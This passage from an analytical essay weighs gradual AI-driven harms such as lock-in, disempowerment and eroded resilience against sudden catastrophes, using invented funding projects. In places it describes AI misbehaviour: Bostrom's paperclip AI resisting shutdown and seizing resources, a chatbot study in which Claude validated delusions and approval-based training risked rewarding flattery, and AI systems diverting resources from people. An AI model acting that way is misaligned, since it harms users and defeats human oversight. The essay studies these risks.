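None of this evidence settles whether AI could make an arrangement permanent, because no past government had AI systems to enforce its rules. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it comes to rest in a slot. The analogy shows that history could become stable even though it has always changed so far, but it gives no reason to expect this. Any such reason has to come from the mechanisms that would cause lock-in, which nobody has yet seen work.

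Competition might also prevent lock-in. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi notes that nobody chose agriculture, which spread because of competitive pressure. He argues that similar pressures could lead to a future almost nobody wants unless there is a world government, strong coordination between countries or a strong advantage for defenders. All three could also make lock-in possible. The economist Robin Hanson adds in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. But a regime that lasted that long would still determine almost everything in the futures this debate usually considers.

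People who think that only extinction has lasting effects cannot easily defend Maxipok either. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this view supports maximising the chance that some civilisation survives, and an AI that replaced humanity would probably build one. Even the effects of extinction may be less permanent than they seem. MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would have a better than even chance of eventually building a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears.

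He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. MacAskill and Assadi also think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Both are personal judgements that the historical record cannot confirm.

### When a lock-in is already an existential catastrophe

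Defenders of Maxipok can accept much of this argument without giving up their rule. A permanent global dictatorship that destroyed 95% of the future's value would be an existential catastrophe, so following Maxipok already means trying to prevent it. The two sides disagree only about smaller permanent losses, such as the 5% loss in the world government example.

How much this matters depends on how common such partial losses are. A defender might think that most arrangements able to last forever would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Nearly all the important lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes. The best reason to doubt this is that several groups might divide space between them, which could easily produce a future worth 40% or 70% of the maximum.

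Maxipok is also only a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can still be useful if it makes one bad recommendation. MacAskill and Assadi criticise a stricter version, on which any action close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. Their example shows that this can be false. To show that people should stop using the rule of thumb, they would also need evidence that aiming at better lock-ins leads to better decisions in practice.

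The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to destroy the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should last forever. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, MacAskill accepted that preventing extinction appeals to a broader coalition, which makes it more tractable, while work on the long-term trajectory is more neglected. A funder who is unsure which values are best can still support measures that delay permanent decisions. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that require governments to renew major treaties. Such measures have quasi-option value, because they let people use what they learn in the meantime.

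### Which structural harms gain priority

The argument most strongly supports work on who controls advanced AI. If a handful of executives or officials can decide whom the most capable systems obey, they may be able to turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. A later government might ordinarily repair gradual damage to elections, courts and the press, but in the countries that lead in AI, that damage could become permanent if AGI arrived first. The risk of mass surveillance also becomes a higher priority, because a government might introduce surveillance to stop terrorists from making bioweapons and later use it to stop anyone from challenging the government.

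Some issues that now affect few people also become higher priorities. These include the rules for owning resources in space, the design of any global government, and the legal rights of digital minds, if such minds can be harmed. MacAskill and Assadi call problems of this size "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A 5% risk of a power seizure would meet that threshold if people could eliminate the risk, a seizure had a 20% chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent regime would make the future 10% worse.

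Most present harms have no comparable way of becoming permanent. By this reasoning, ending the biased benefits system in Project A would have to improve humanity's entire future by one part in 100,000 to match Project B. The Dutch and Australian schemes did terrible damage, but both ended within years, and nobody has shown that either changed which institutions will govern the far future. Wrongful arrests, underpaid data work and biased hiring software are similar. The argument does not weaken the claims of the people these harms affect, so a funder moved by those claims has no reason to change course.

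Discrimination could become a higher priority if it affected who had a say in writing permanent rules. Suppose a government used biased software to decide who could vote or hold office, and then handed enforcement of its constitution to AI. A prejudice that later generations might have abandoned could then become permanent. The same bias in a loan company's software would rarely have that effect. A gradual loss of human influence over the economy and the state could also become permanent, even if nobody seized power.

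## Gradual harm as a path to existential catastrophe

Some writers argue that slow harms could end up as bad as sudden catastrophes. If so, a funder who cares only about preventing existential catastrophe has a reason to fund work on slow harms too. In Kasirzadeh's version of the argument, AI weakens society until a shock destroys it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which people gradually lose the ability to influence the economy and the state. This need not involve a collapse, since both could keep running, perhaps better than before.

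### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the usual view that an existential catastrophe from AI would come from an abrupt, large-scale event. Her main example is a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous, in which someone tells an AI far more capable than any human to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI might kill people to stop them from switching it off, and turn everything it could reach, including human bodies, into paperclips. Each resource it gained would make it harder to stop. It would need no malice to do this, because staying switched on and controlling resources help with almost any goal.

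Her accumulative hypothesis involves many AI systems, none of which could threaten humanity alone. She compares their effects to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate. Grey and Segerie trace a similar distinction to 2019 work by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

To explain how limited damage could end in collapse, Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. She describes four stages:

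- A perturbation is the initial disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model.
- The disturbance then spreads to other systems that depend on the first, much as the failure of one power station can affect a whole grid.
- In a cascade, the effects grow as they travel. One AI's error becomes another's input, or a disturbance loops back and makes the original problem worse.
- A transition happens at a threshold, where a small extra disturbance changes the whole system, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

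In the decisive case, a single AI starts this process and quickly reaches every part of society. In the accumulative case, different AI systems disturb different parts of society, and the disturbances amplify one another when they interact. Society also becomes less able to correct itself, so each new problem is more likely to make the others worse.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Political obstacles and corporate resistance to taxes have kept a universal basic income from making up for the lost wages. Both democracies and dictatorships use AI to watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate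 almost impossible, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose power, and already unstable financial markets crash. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI errors that had seemed minor begin to disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

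A sudden cyberattack sets off this collapse, so a government could also prevent the collapse by stopping the attack. The attack does so much damage because slow harms have weakened a society that might otherwise have survived it.

The weakest step is the last one, from global disorder to irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that the world would fail to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in many different places and circumstances, so some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Recovery also wouldn't require restoring today's institutions, only some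 viable civilisation.

The evidence is better for an earlier step, in which a system becomes fragile without anyone noticing. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the example of banks, which kept less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system coped with shocks until reserves fell below a critical level. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a similar danger in farming. If food producers relied on connected AI systems for irrigation, pest control and transport, one failure could spread quickly through the food supply, especially if many producers used the same technology. Experts judge that this could happen, but nobody has yet observed such a failure.

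### How lost resilience adds up

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the loss of resilience could matter. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a severe shock each year, and society would fail to recover from one such shock in ten. The yearly risk of an unrecoverable disaster is then 0.2%. Over 50 years, the risk is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%.

Now suppose that slow harms weaken society until, in the fiftieth year, it would fail to recover from half of such shocks. The yearly risk rises steadily from 0.2% to 1%, and the total risk reaches about 26%. Shocks are no more common than before, so the loss of resilience causes the whole increase.

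| What happens | Yearly risk | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience holds | 0.2% throughout | 9.5% |
| Resilience erodes steadily | Rises from 0.2% to 1% | 26% |
| Resilience erodes, but shocks are half as common | Rises from 0.1% to 0.5% | 14% |
| Erosion stops after 10 years | Rises to 0.35%, then stays there | 15% |
| Erosion stops after 25 years | Rises to 0.6%, then stays there | 22% |
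| Erosion reverses after 25 years | Rises to 0.6%, then falls back to 0.2% | 18% |

Stopping the erosion early reduces risk much more than stopping it late. But making shocks half as common also reduces risk by 12 percentage points, so the model is no reason to neglect sudden events.

People would find it hard to tell from experience which of these worlds they lived in. After 25 years, the chance that no disaster has happened is 95% if resilience has held and 91% if it has eroded steadily. Thresholds would make the problem worse. The yearly risk might stay at 0.2% for 40 years and then jump to 2% because society could no longer recover from any severe shock. The total risk would then be about 25%, but there would be no rise to observe during the first 40 years.

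The result depends almost entirely on how fast resilience erodes. If the yearly risk rose only to 0.25%, the total would be about 11%, barely more than with no erosion. Nobody has measured how much AI reduces society's ability to recover, or shown that it does so on balance. AI might also help people detect outbreaks or repair power grids faster. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need simulations and better ways to identify dangerous thresholds, but she sees no inherent reason to consider her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, but a funder would still need to estimate how probable each hypothesis is.

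### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and governments often give people much of what they want, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these institutions have always needed people to do the work. The paper argues that if AI replaces people in most roles, this dependence will disappear and deliberate control will weaken too.

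About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the country's output. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they work. If AI does the work, wages no longer connect production to what people want. Competition would make the change hard to resist, because a company that insisted on human decisions could lose business to a faster rival. Companies and workers would also have less reason to invest in skills that AI might soon make obsolete, which would make replacing people even more attractive.

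Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful ideologies could become. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an ideology even if it did nothing for people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of machines helping to spread a pattern of behaviour. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, later AI models learned from them, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

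Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. AI could make people's cooperation unnecessary for everyday government as well as for a coup, and security forces using AI might suppress protests before they threatened the government.

The paper's closest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, extends the comparison to governments that would be funded by revenue from AI. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty" is overstated. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich countries whose citizens have little say over who governs them, so they better illustrate losing influence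 without losing income. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such revenue.

Institutions can need people's labour without serving them. Slave economies depended completely on the people they abused. Many governments also support pensioners who no longer work, partly because they vote and have families. The historical argument is therefore strongest where people could withhold something rulers needed, whether labour, taxes or obedience.

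### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but their share of influence shrinks, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people control 99% of an economy and AI systems control 1%. The human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 15%. After 50 years, people are more than four times as rich, but they control only 29% of the economy. AI systems might later outbid them for land and energy, so that even food became hard to afford.

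People could try to use one institution to correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for their livelihood just as the government stopped depending on them for revenue. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

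Researchers disagree about whether relative disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think that losing control over the economy would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter test, under which people must permanently lose both meaningful influence and any realistic way to restore it. Handing decisions to AI doesn't meet that test as long as people can still take them back.

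### Evidence from conversations with an AI

If AI is already weakening people's judgement, their use of chatbots might show signs of it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

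They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

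| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the person had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the person had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| A person in a severely vulnerable state | About 1 in 300 |

In some of the worst cases, the chatbot agreed with people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, people sent a partner or family member messages the chatbot had written and regretted it at once. Most people in the problematic conversations had asked for the validation or instructions they received. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

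The researchers also examined more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The cause of the rise is unclear, because users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Conversations with this potential also received more approval than average, so a company that trained its models mainly to win immediate approval might encourage the problem. However, approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. In a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training did little to encourage or discourage responses with disempowerment potential.

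The study covers one company's product and examines each conversation in isolation. Many people who were harmed may never have come back to say so, which would make the measured rates of actual harm too low. The study also had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the same people would have done better by asking friends or using a search engine.

The results provide even less evidence about whether humanity is losing control of its institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection, in which people working with AI could outcompete people working alone even if the joint work reflected human values less well, but they did not test this. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% in software development. Software development made up about 40% of use and is the kind of work where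 economic competition is likely to be strongest.

### Whether owners of capital would keep control

Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the work on AI-enabled coups, accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that some will still own capital, such as company shares, and can have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax anything left over. In the example of the growing economy, Davidson would question why the AI systems own the part they run.

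Davidson thinks wealthy people would also keep their cultural influence, because they would decide what to buy. The few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep their power, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. He therefore expects power to end up with a small elite, even if nobody deliberately seizes it. He guesses that if developers learn to align AI with people's intentions, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

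Two recent papers add conditions to this argument. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an economy in which people and AI systems both accumulate capital, but only as long as the AI systems respect human property rights. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), where the gains from automation go is a hard economic question that depends on how several markets respond.

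Members of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team replied in the comments on Davidson's post that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. They argued that someone who loses their savings today can still work, but someone who lives entirely on investments could starve if those investments were lost. They also noted that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in several leading AI companies. One of them compared future owners to the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes that he doesn't control. Another commenter objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were both beheaded.

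Whether a small elite or no human ends up in control may matter little to most people, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If Davidson is right, wider ownership of capital and limits on the power of those who run AI companies would address most of the danger. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, even the owners could lose control as competition forces them to delegate more and more decisions to AI.

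Davidson also thinks that most work on this problem can wait, because a gradual danger will become easier to understand as it develops and people will have better AI to help them respond. This is reasonable if people keep the power to act on what they learn, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that power. Davidson tried to construct the best version of their scenario, with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. In it, people keep using AI systems that divert most resources to worthless ends, because anyone who refuses falls behind, and new ideologies persuade them that nothing is wrong. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

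### Whether societies would stay passive

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both assume AI will advance without interruption while people lose influence and do little about it. He says feedback in their scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies also interpret what is happening, organise and resist.

Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the later Swing Riots, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for instance, may cushion job losses better than the United States because it has a stronger tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers. A single worldwide slide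 into disempowerment is therefore less likely than several different paths.

He calls one possibility a "social singularity", in which people expect very advanced AI and react so strongly that they change its course before it arrives. They might slow or stop its development, or the conflict might strengthen the people already in power.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose account includes citizens resisting surveillance and allows for temporary recoveries. But neither scenario gives much detail on why resistance would fail. If protest and regulation reversed the erosion after 25 years, the total risk in the model would be 18% instead of 26%.

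Jedlička's examples also show the limits of resistance. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed them, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when employers and governments no longer need people. Resistance may therefore work best early. It could also cause some of the instability Kasirzadeh fears, since her scenario also includes riots and wars. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt.

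### Which slow harms gain priority

On this view, a slow harm deserves priority if it makes society less able to survive shocks or people less able to correct their institutions. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give equal attention to decisive risks and to how social harms could build up. She recommends central controls on the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators that watch different sectors and share their findings. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

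Vredenburgh gives two reasons why governments may find gradual harm harder to guard against than a sudden disaster. Warning accidents are less likely to prompt action, because a weakened system can keep absorbing small failures until it reaches a tipping point. Rules that require precaution may not help if officials assess one AI system at a time. Each new system brings a clear benefit and adds only a little risk, so each one passes, even when the total risk would justify stopping. She suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks use to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock.

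The view could change the ranking of the invented projects. Project B, which makes an AI disaster less likely, cuts the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. In the rising-risk model, ending the biased benefits system in Project A would cut the chance of unrecoverable disaster by the same amount if it prevented about one part in 15,000 of the erosion. That is smaller than the share of the world's population the system affects, which is about one person in 8,000. But the calculation assumes the model's very high risk of collapse, and nobody has shown that wrongly refused payments make a society less able to survive a cyberattack or an epidemic.

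Many slow harms may never lead to existential catastrophe. Racial segregation in the American South lasted for generations without causing the United States to collapse, and a government can mistreat a poor minority for decades while its power stations, courts and armies work well. Project A would save its claimants 200,000 life-years even if their suffering endangered nobody else, but a funder who cared about slow harms only as a route to catastrophe would then have no reason to pay for it.

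## The objection that the comparison makes no sense

All the views described so far assume that a funder can compare slow structural harms with sudden catastrophes. There are four main reasons to doubt this. People use "risk" in different senses, there may be no common scale for measuring both lives and freedom, the probabilities may be guesses, and a slow harm and a shock may be dangerous mainly in combination.

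### What "risk" refers to

"Risk" can mean an unwanted event, such as lung cancer, or its cause, such as smoking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). It can also mean the event's probability, or the expected loss, which is probability multiplied by severity. In decision theory, people choose "under risk" when they know the probabilities, as with a fair die, and "under uncertainty" when they don't.

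In Kasirzadeh's examples from AI, "risk" means a cause when someone calls insufficient testing a risk, and a probability when someone says the risk of a wrong answer is 5%. It can also mean expected loss. If a medical chatbot has a 1% chance of giving bad advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk in this sense is $5,000 per consultation.

A list of AI risks that includes poor testing, bias and extinction mixes causes with outcomes. Ranking its items is like asking whether smoking is worse than lung cancer. Power concentration is especially hard to classify because it is both an outcome and a possible cause of further harm. Suppose one seizure of power in ten leads to a war that kills 10 million people. Project C, which cuts the chance of a seizure by 0.1 percentage points, would then avert 1,000 deaths in expectation and also protect political freedom. A funder who listed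 those deaths under both "power concentration" and "war" would count them twice.

The best reply is that funders choose between actions and do not have to rank categories. For each project, they can compare what would happen to people with and without it, which counts the 1,000 deaths only once. This doesn't solve the problem for surveys in which experts score causes and outcomes on one scale of severity.

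A funder that refuses to compare the harms still makes a trade-off between them whenever it sets a budget. A foundation that spends its only $10 million on Project B averts 10,000 expected deaths at $1,000 each, and gives up whatever the money would have achieved in A or C. But its budget is no evidence that this was the right trade-off, because the foundation might have chosen B out of habit or by tossing a coin.

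### Lives and political freedom

Even with clear categories, a funder choosing between B and C has to weigh deaths averted against political freedom kept. These values may be incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures both. Some philosophers use the word when one option is better but nobody can say by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses a stricter definition, under which neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

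The main argument that such cases exist is the small-improvement argument, which Chang (2002) defends in *The Possibility of Parity*. Suppose a funder has studied B and C carefully and judges that neither is better. They might be exactly equal. To test this, imagine an improved B that averts 10,001 deaths instead of 10,000. The improved B is better than the original, so if the original were exactly equal to C, the improved B would be better than C. Yet the funder may reasonably feel that one more life doesn't settle a choice between such different goods. If so, the original B and C were not equal.

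Many philosophers conclude that such options cannot be compared. Chang thinks they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She imagines a row of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang finds it implausible that one small difference along the row could make comparison impossible, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Similarly, if we reduced the number of deaths B averts one at a time until it averted only one, C would clearly be better. If a difference of one death can't make the projects incomparable, the original B is comparable with C, even though it is neither better, worse nor equal.

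Chang cares about this because she believes people can justify a choice only if the options are comparable. On her view, a funder who finds B and C on a par could have good grounds for choosing either. Hsieh (2007) argues in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* that people can also justify choosing between incomparable options.

Critics reply that one project may be better even if the funder can't tell which. Chang answers with someone who prefers neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea, and still doesn't prefer the tea when it is slightly more fragrant. That person knows everything relevant about which drink tastes better to them. Her answer is less convincing for B and C, since nobody knows everything relevant about life under a future dictatorship. She adds that people often reach such judgements after long, careful study, so anyone who calls them all mistaken needs to explain the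 mistake.

Another possibility is that "better" is vague, like "bald". The argument about the sculptors resembles the old puzzle in which plucking one hair at a time never seems to make a man bald. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness, but philosophers still dispute whether it does.

A funder often doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the difficulty arises mainly when the options are fairly evenly matched. If one project would avert 10 million deaths and another would slightly reduce the chance of a rigged election in one small town, almost anyone would choose the first. Regret isn't good evidence of incommensurability, because, as the philosopher James Griffin points out, a loss can be irreplaceable even when the choice is easy. Someone who much prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate still misses out on the chocolate.

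### Probabilities without a sound basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are not based on any method. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but there is no record of events comparable to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the "superforecasters", people with strong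 records on other questions, gave figures at least 100 times lower.

Track records don't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it, and the second does too, except that he never gives a figure below 1%. The second would therefore report a one-in-a-million danger as 10,000 times more likely than it is. Yet it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

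Their objection concerns public policy, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a better justification than a guess. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk.

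Aryeh Englander, a reader replying on AI Snake Oil, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a defensible political principle, but the philosopher Huw Price puts it on those who want to set the danger aside. The objection also applies to estimates of a future concentration of power.

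A rough probability can still be precise enough for a particular decision. Suppose Project B removes a tenth of the risk of an AI disaster. It matches Project A if it cuts the risk by 0.05 percentage points, so B is better whenever the risk is above 0.5%. A funder who was sure the risk lay between 1% and 12% could therefore rank the two projects without knowing the exact figure. But if the range were as wide as in the tournament, from 0.12% to 12%, B could save anywhere from 48,000 to 4.8 million life-years, and whether it beat Project A would depend on which estimate was right.

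Even good probabilities for the direct effects would leave out most of what an action causes. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), starts with the simple case of helping an old woman across the road. This slightly delays other people, and so can change which children they conceive and everything those children go on to do. These effects will probably matter far more than the help itself. But helping is no more likely than not helping to lead to a future dictator, for example, so the unknown effects cancel out in the expected value, even though they won't actually cancel out.

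Greaves thinks the problem is more serious when there are specific reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for instance, affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Project B could raise a similar problem if it paid for surveillance that a later government could misuse. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

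One response is to accept a range of probabilities and ask which projects are permissible given that range. At 0.12%, A is better than B, but at 12%, B is better. A liberal rule forbids a project only if another does better at every probability in the range, so it permits both. A strict rule forbids a project if another does better at even one, so it forbids both. On a third rule, there is no fact about whether either is permissible. Greaves thinks this rule best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable, but a funder can't use it to decide what to do.

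She also suggests, in reply, that perhaps a rational person should settle on a best estimate and use it. She adds that if this kind of uncertainty made choice impossible, governments couldn't set taxes and people couldn't decide whether to have children. Most people make such decisions somewhat arbitrarily and don't think they have acted irrationally. This is a good reason to keep making decisions, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable.

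### When the harms work together

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, slow harms weaken society until a shock causes collapse. A funder may want to know how much of the danger comes from the slow harms and how much from the shock. The invented probabilities below show why that question may have no single answer.

| Chance of collapse | No shock | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| No erosion | 0% | 1% |
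| Erosion | 1% | 20% |

If both are present, removing either the erosion or the shock lowers the risk from 20% to 1%, or by 19 points. These reductions can't be shares of the risk, because they add up to 38 points and the total is only 20. Averaging how much each removal lowers the risk when it comes first (19 points) and second (1 point) gives each a share of 10. Those shares add up correctly, but a funder could not learn from them what a project would achieve.

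The funder doesn't need the shares to choose a project. Suppose the erosion is certain to continue but the shock has only a 10% chance of happening, so the risk of collapse is 2.9%. Ending the erosion would cut that risk by 2.8 percentage points, to 0.1%, and ruling out the shock would cut it by 1.9 points, to 1%. If ending the erosion cost twice as much, it would cut the risk by only 1.4 points for the same money, so ruling out the shock would be the better purchase. After that, ending the erosion would cut the risk by only one more point.

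A funder can therefore rank actions even when the harms are inseparable, as long as the ranking accounts for what others are already doing. But someone has to estimate the combined effects of erosion and shock, which nobody has measured for AI.

### Partial rankings

These replies allow many comparisons but may yield only a partial ranking, which puts some options in order and leaves others unranked. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives an example from American liver transplants. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients fairer access to them, but increases transport time and cost. Researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules and recorded several results for each, including total deaths and regional inequality. They could reject any rule that did worse than another on some measures and no better on the rest. They left the choice among the remaining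 rules to policymakers.

The same method works for AI projects. Suppose Project D pays for independent safety and loyalty tests of AI systems that governments buy, and Project E pays for less thorough tests of the same systems. All four projects below cost the same.

| | Expected deaths averted | Cut in the chance of a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Project B | 10,000 | None |
| Project C | None counted | 0.1 points |
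| Project D | 8,000 | 0.05 points |
| Project E | 6,000 | 0.04 points |

E is worse than D on both measures, so nobody has a reason to fund it. To choose among the others, a funder needs some idea of how many deaths averted would be as valuable as a 0.1-point cut in the chance of a seizure. Suppose she is confident only that the figure is between 5,000 and 15,000. She can't rank B against C, because C is better only if the figure is above 10,000. But she can still choose D, which is better than both throughout her range. At 5,000, D is worth 10,500 deaths averted, compared with 10,000 for B. At 15,000, it is worth 15,500, compared with 15,000 for C.

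If she refused to give even a range, she could rule out very little. Wang points out that a test that rejects only options worse on every measure would reject neither preventing the Holocaust nor eating a piece of cake, because preventing the Holocaust provides no cake.

The economist Amartya Sen's rule for choosing among the remaining options is to take any that is not worse than another. A series of such choices can leave someone worse off. A funder might switch from a plan that averts 10,000 deaths to one that protects elections, and later to one that averts 9,000 deaths. If she can't rank either life-saving plan against the elections plan, the rule permits both switches, even though her final plan averts 1,000 fewer deaths than her first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome argues that choosing the elections plan over the first plan also means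 rejecting anything worse than the first plan. She should therefore keep the elections plan unless she is willing to disown her choice of it.

### Building resilience

One way to act without a full ranking is to make society better able to absorb and recover from many kinds of shocks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI, along with policies that reduce uncertainty. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. If they are right, drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would do harm, for instance by worsening inequality, while resilience would still be useful.

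Engineers have long used this idea against dangers whose probabilities they don't know. They often build bridges to carry two or three times the greatest expected load, and they put several safety barriers in a row in case one fails. For AI, a government might keep staff who can run a power grid by hand, or officials who can pay benefits when the software fails.

But barriers can fail together. If each of three safety valves has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be one in a billion if their failures were independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a single fire could destroy all three if they are in the same room. Likewise, three government agencies might seem to provide independent checks while all relying on the same AI model.

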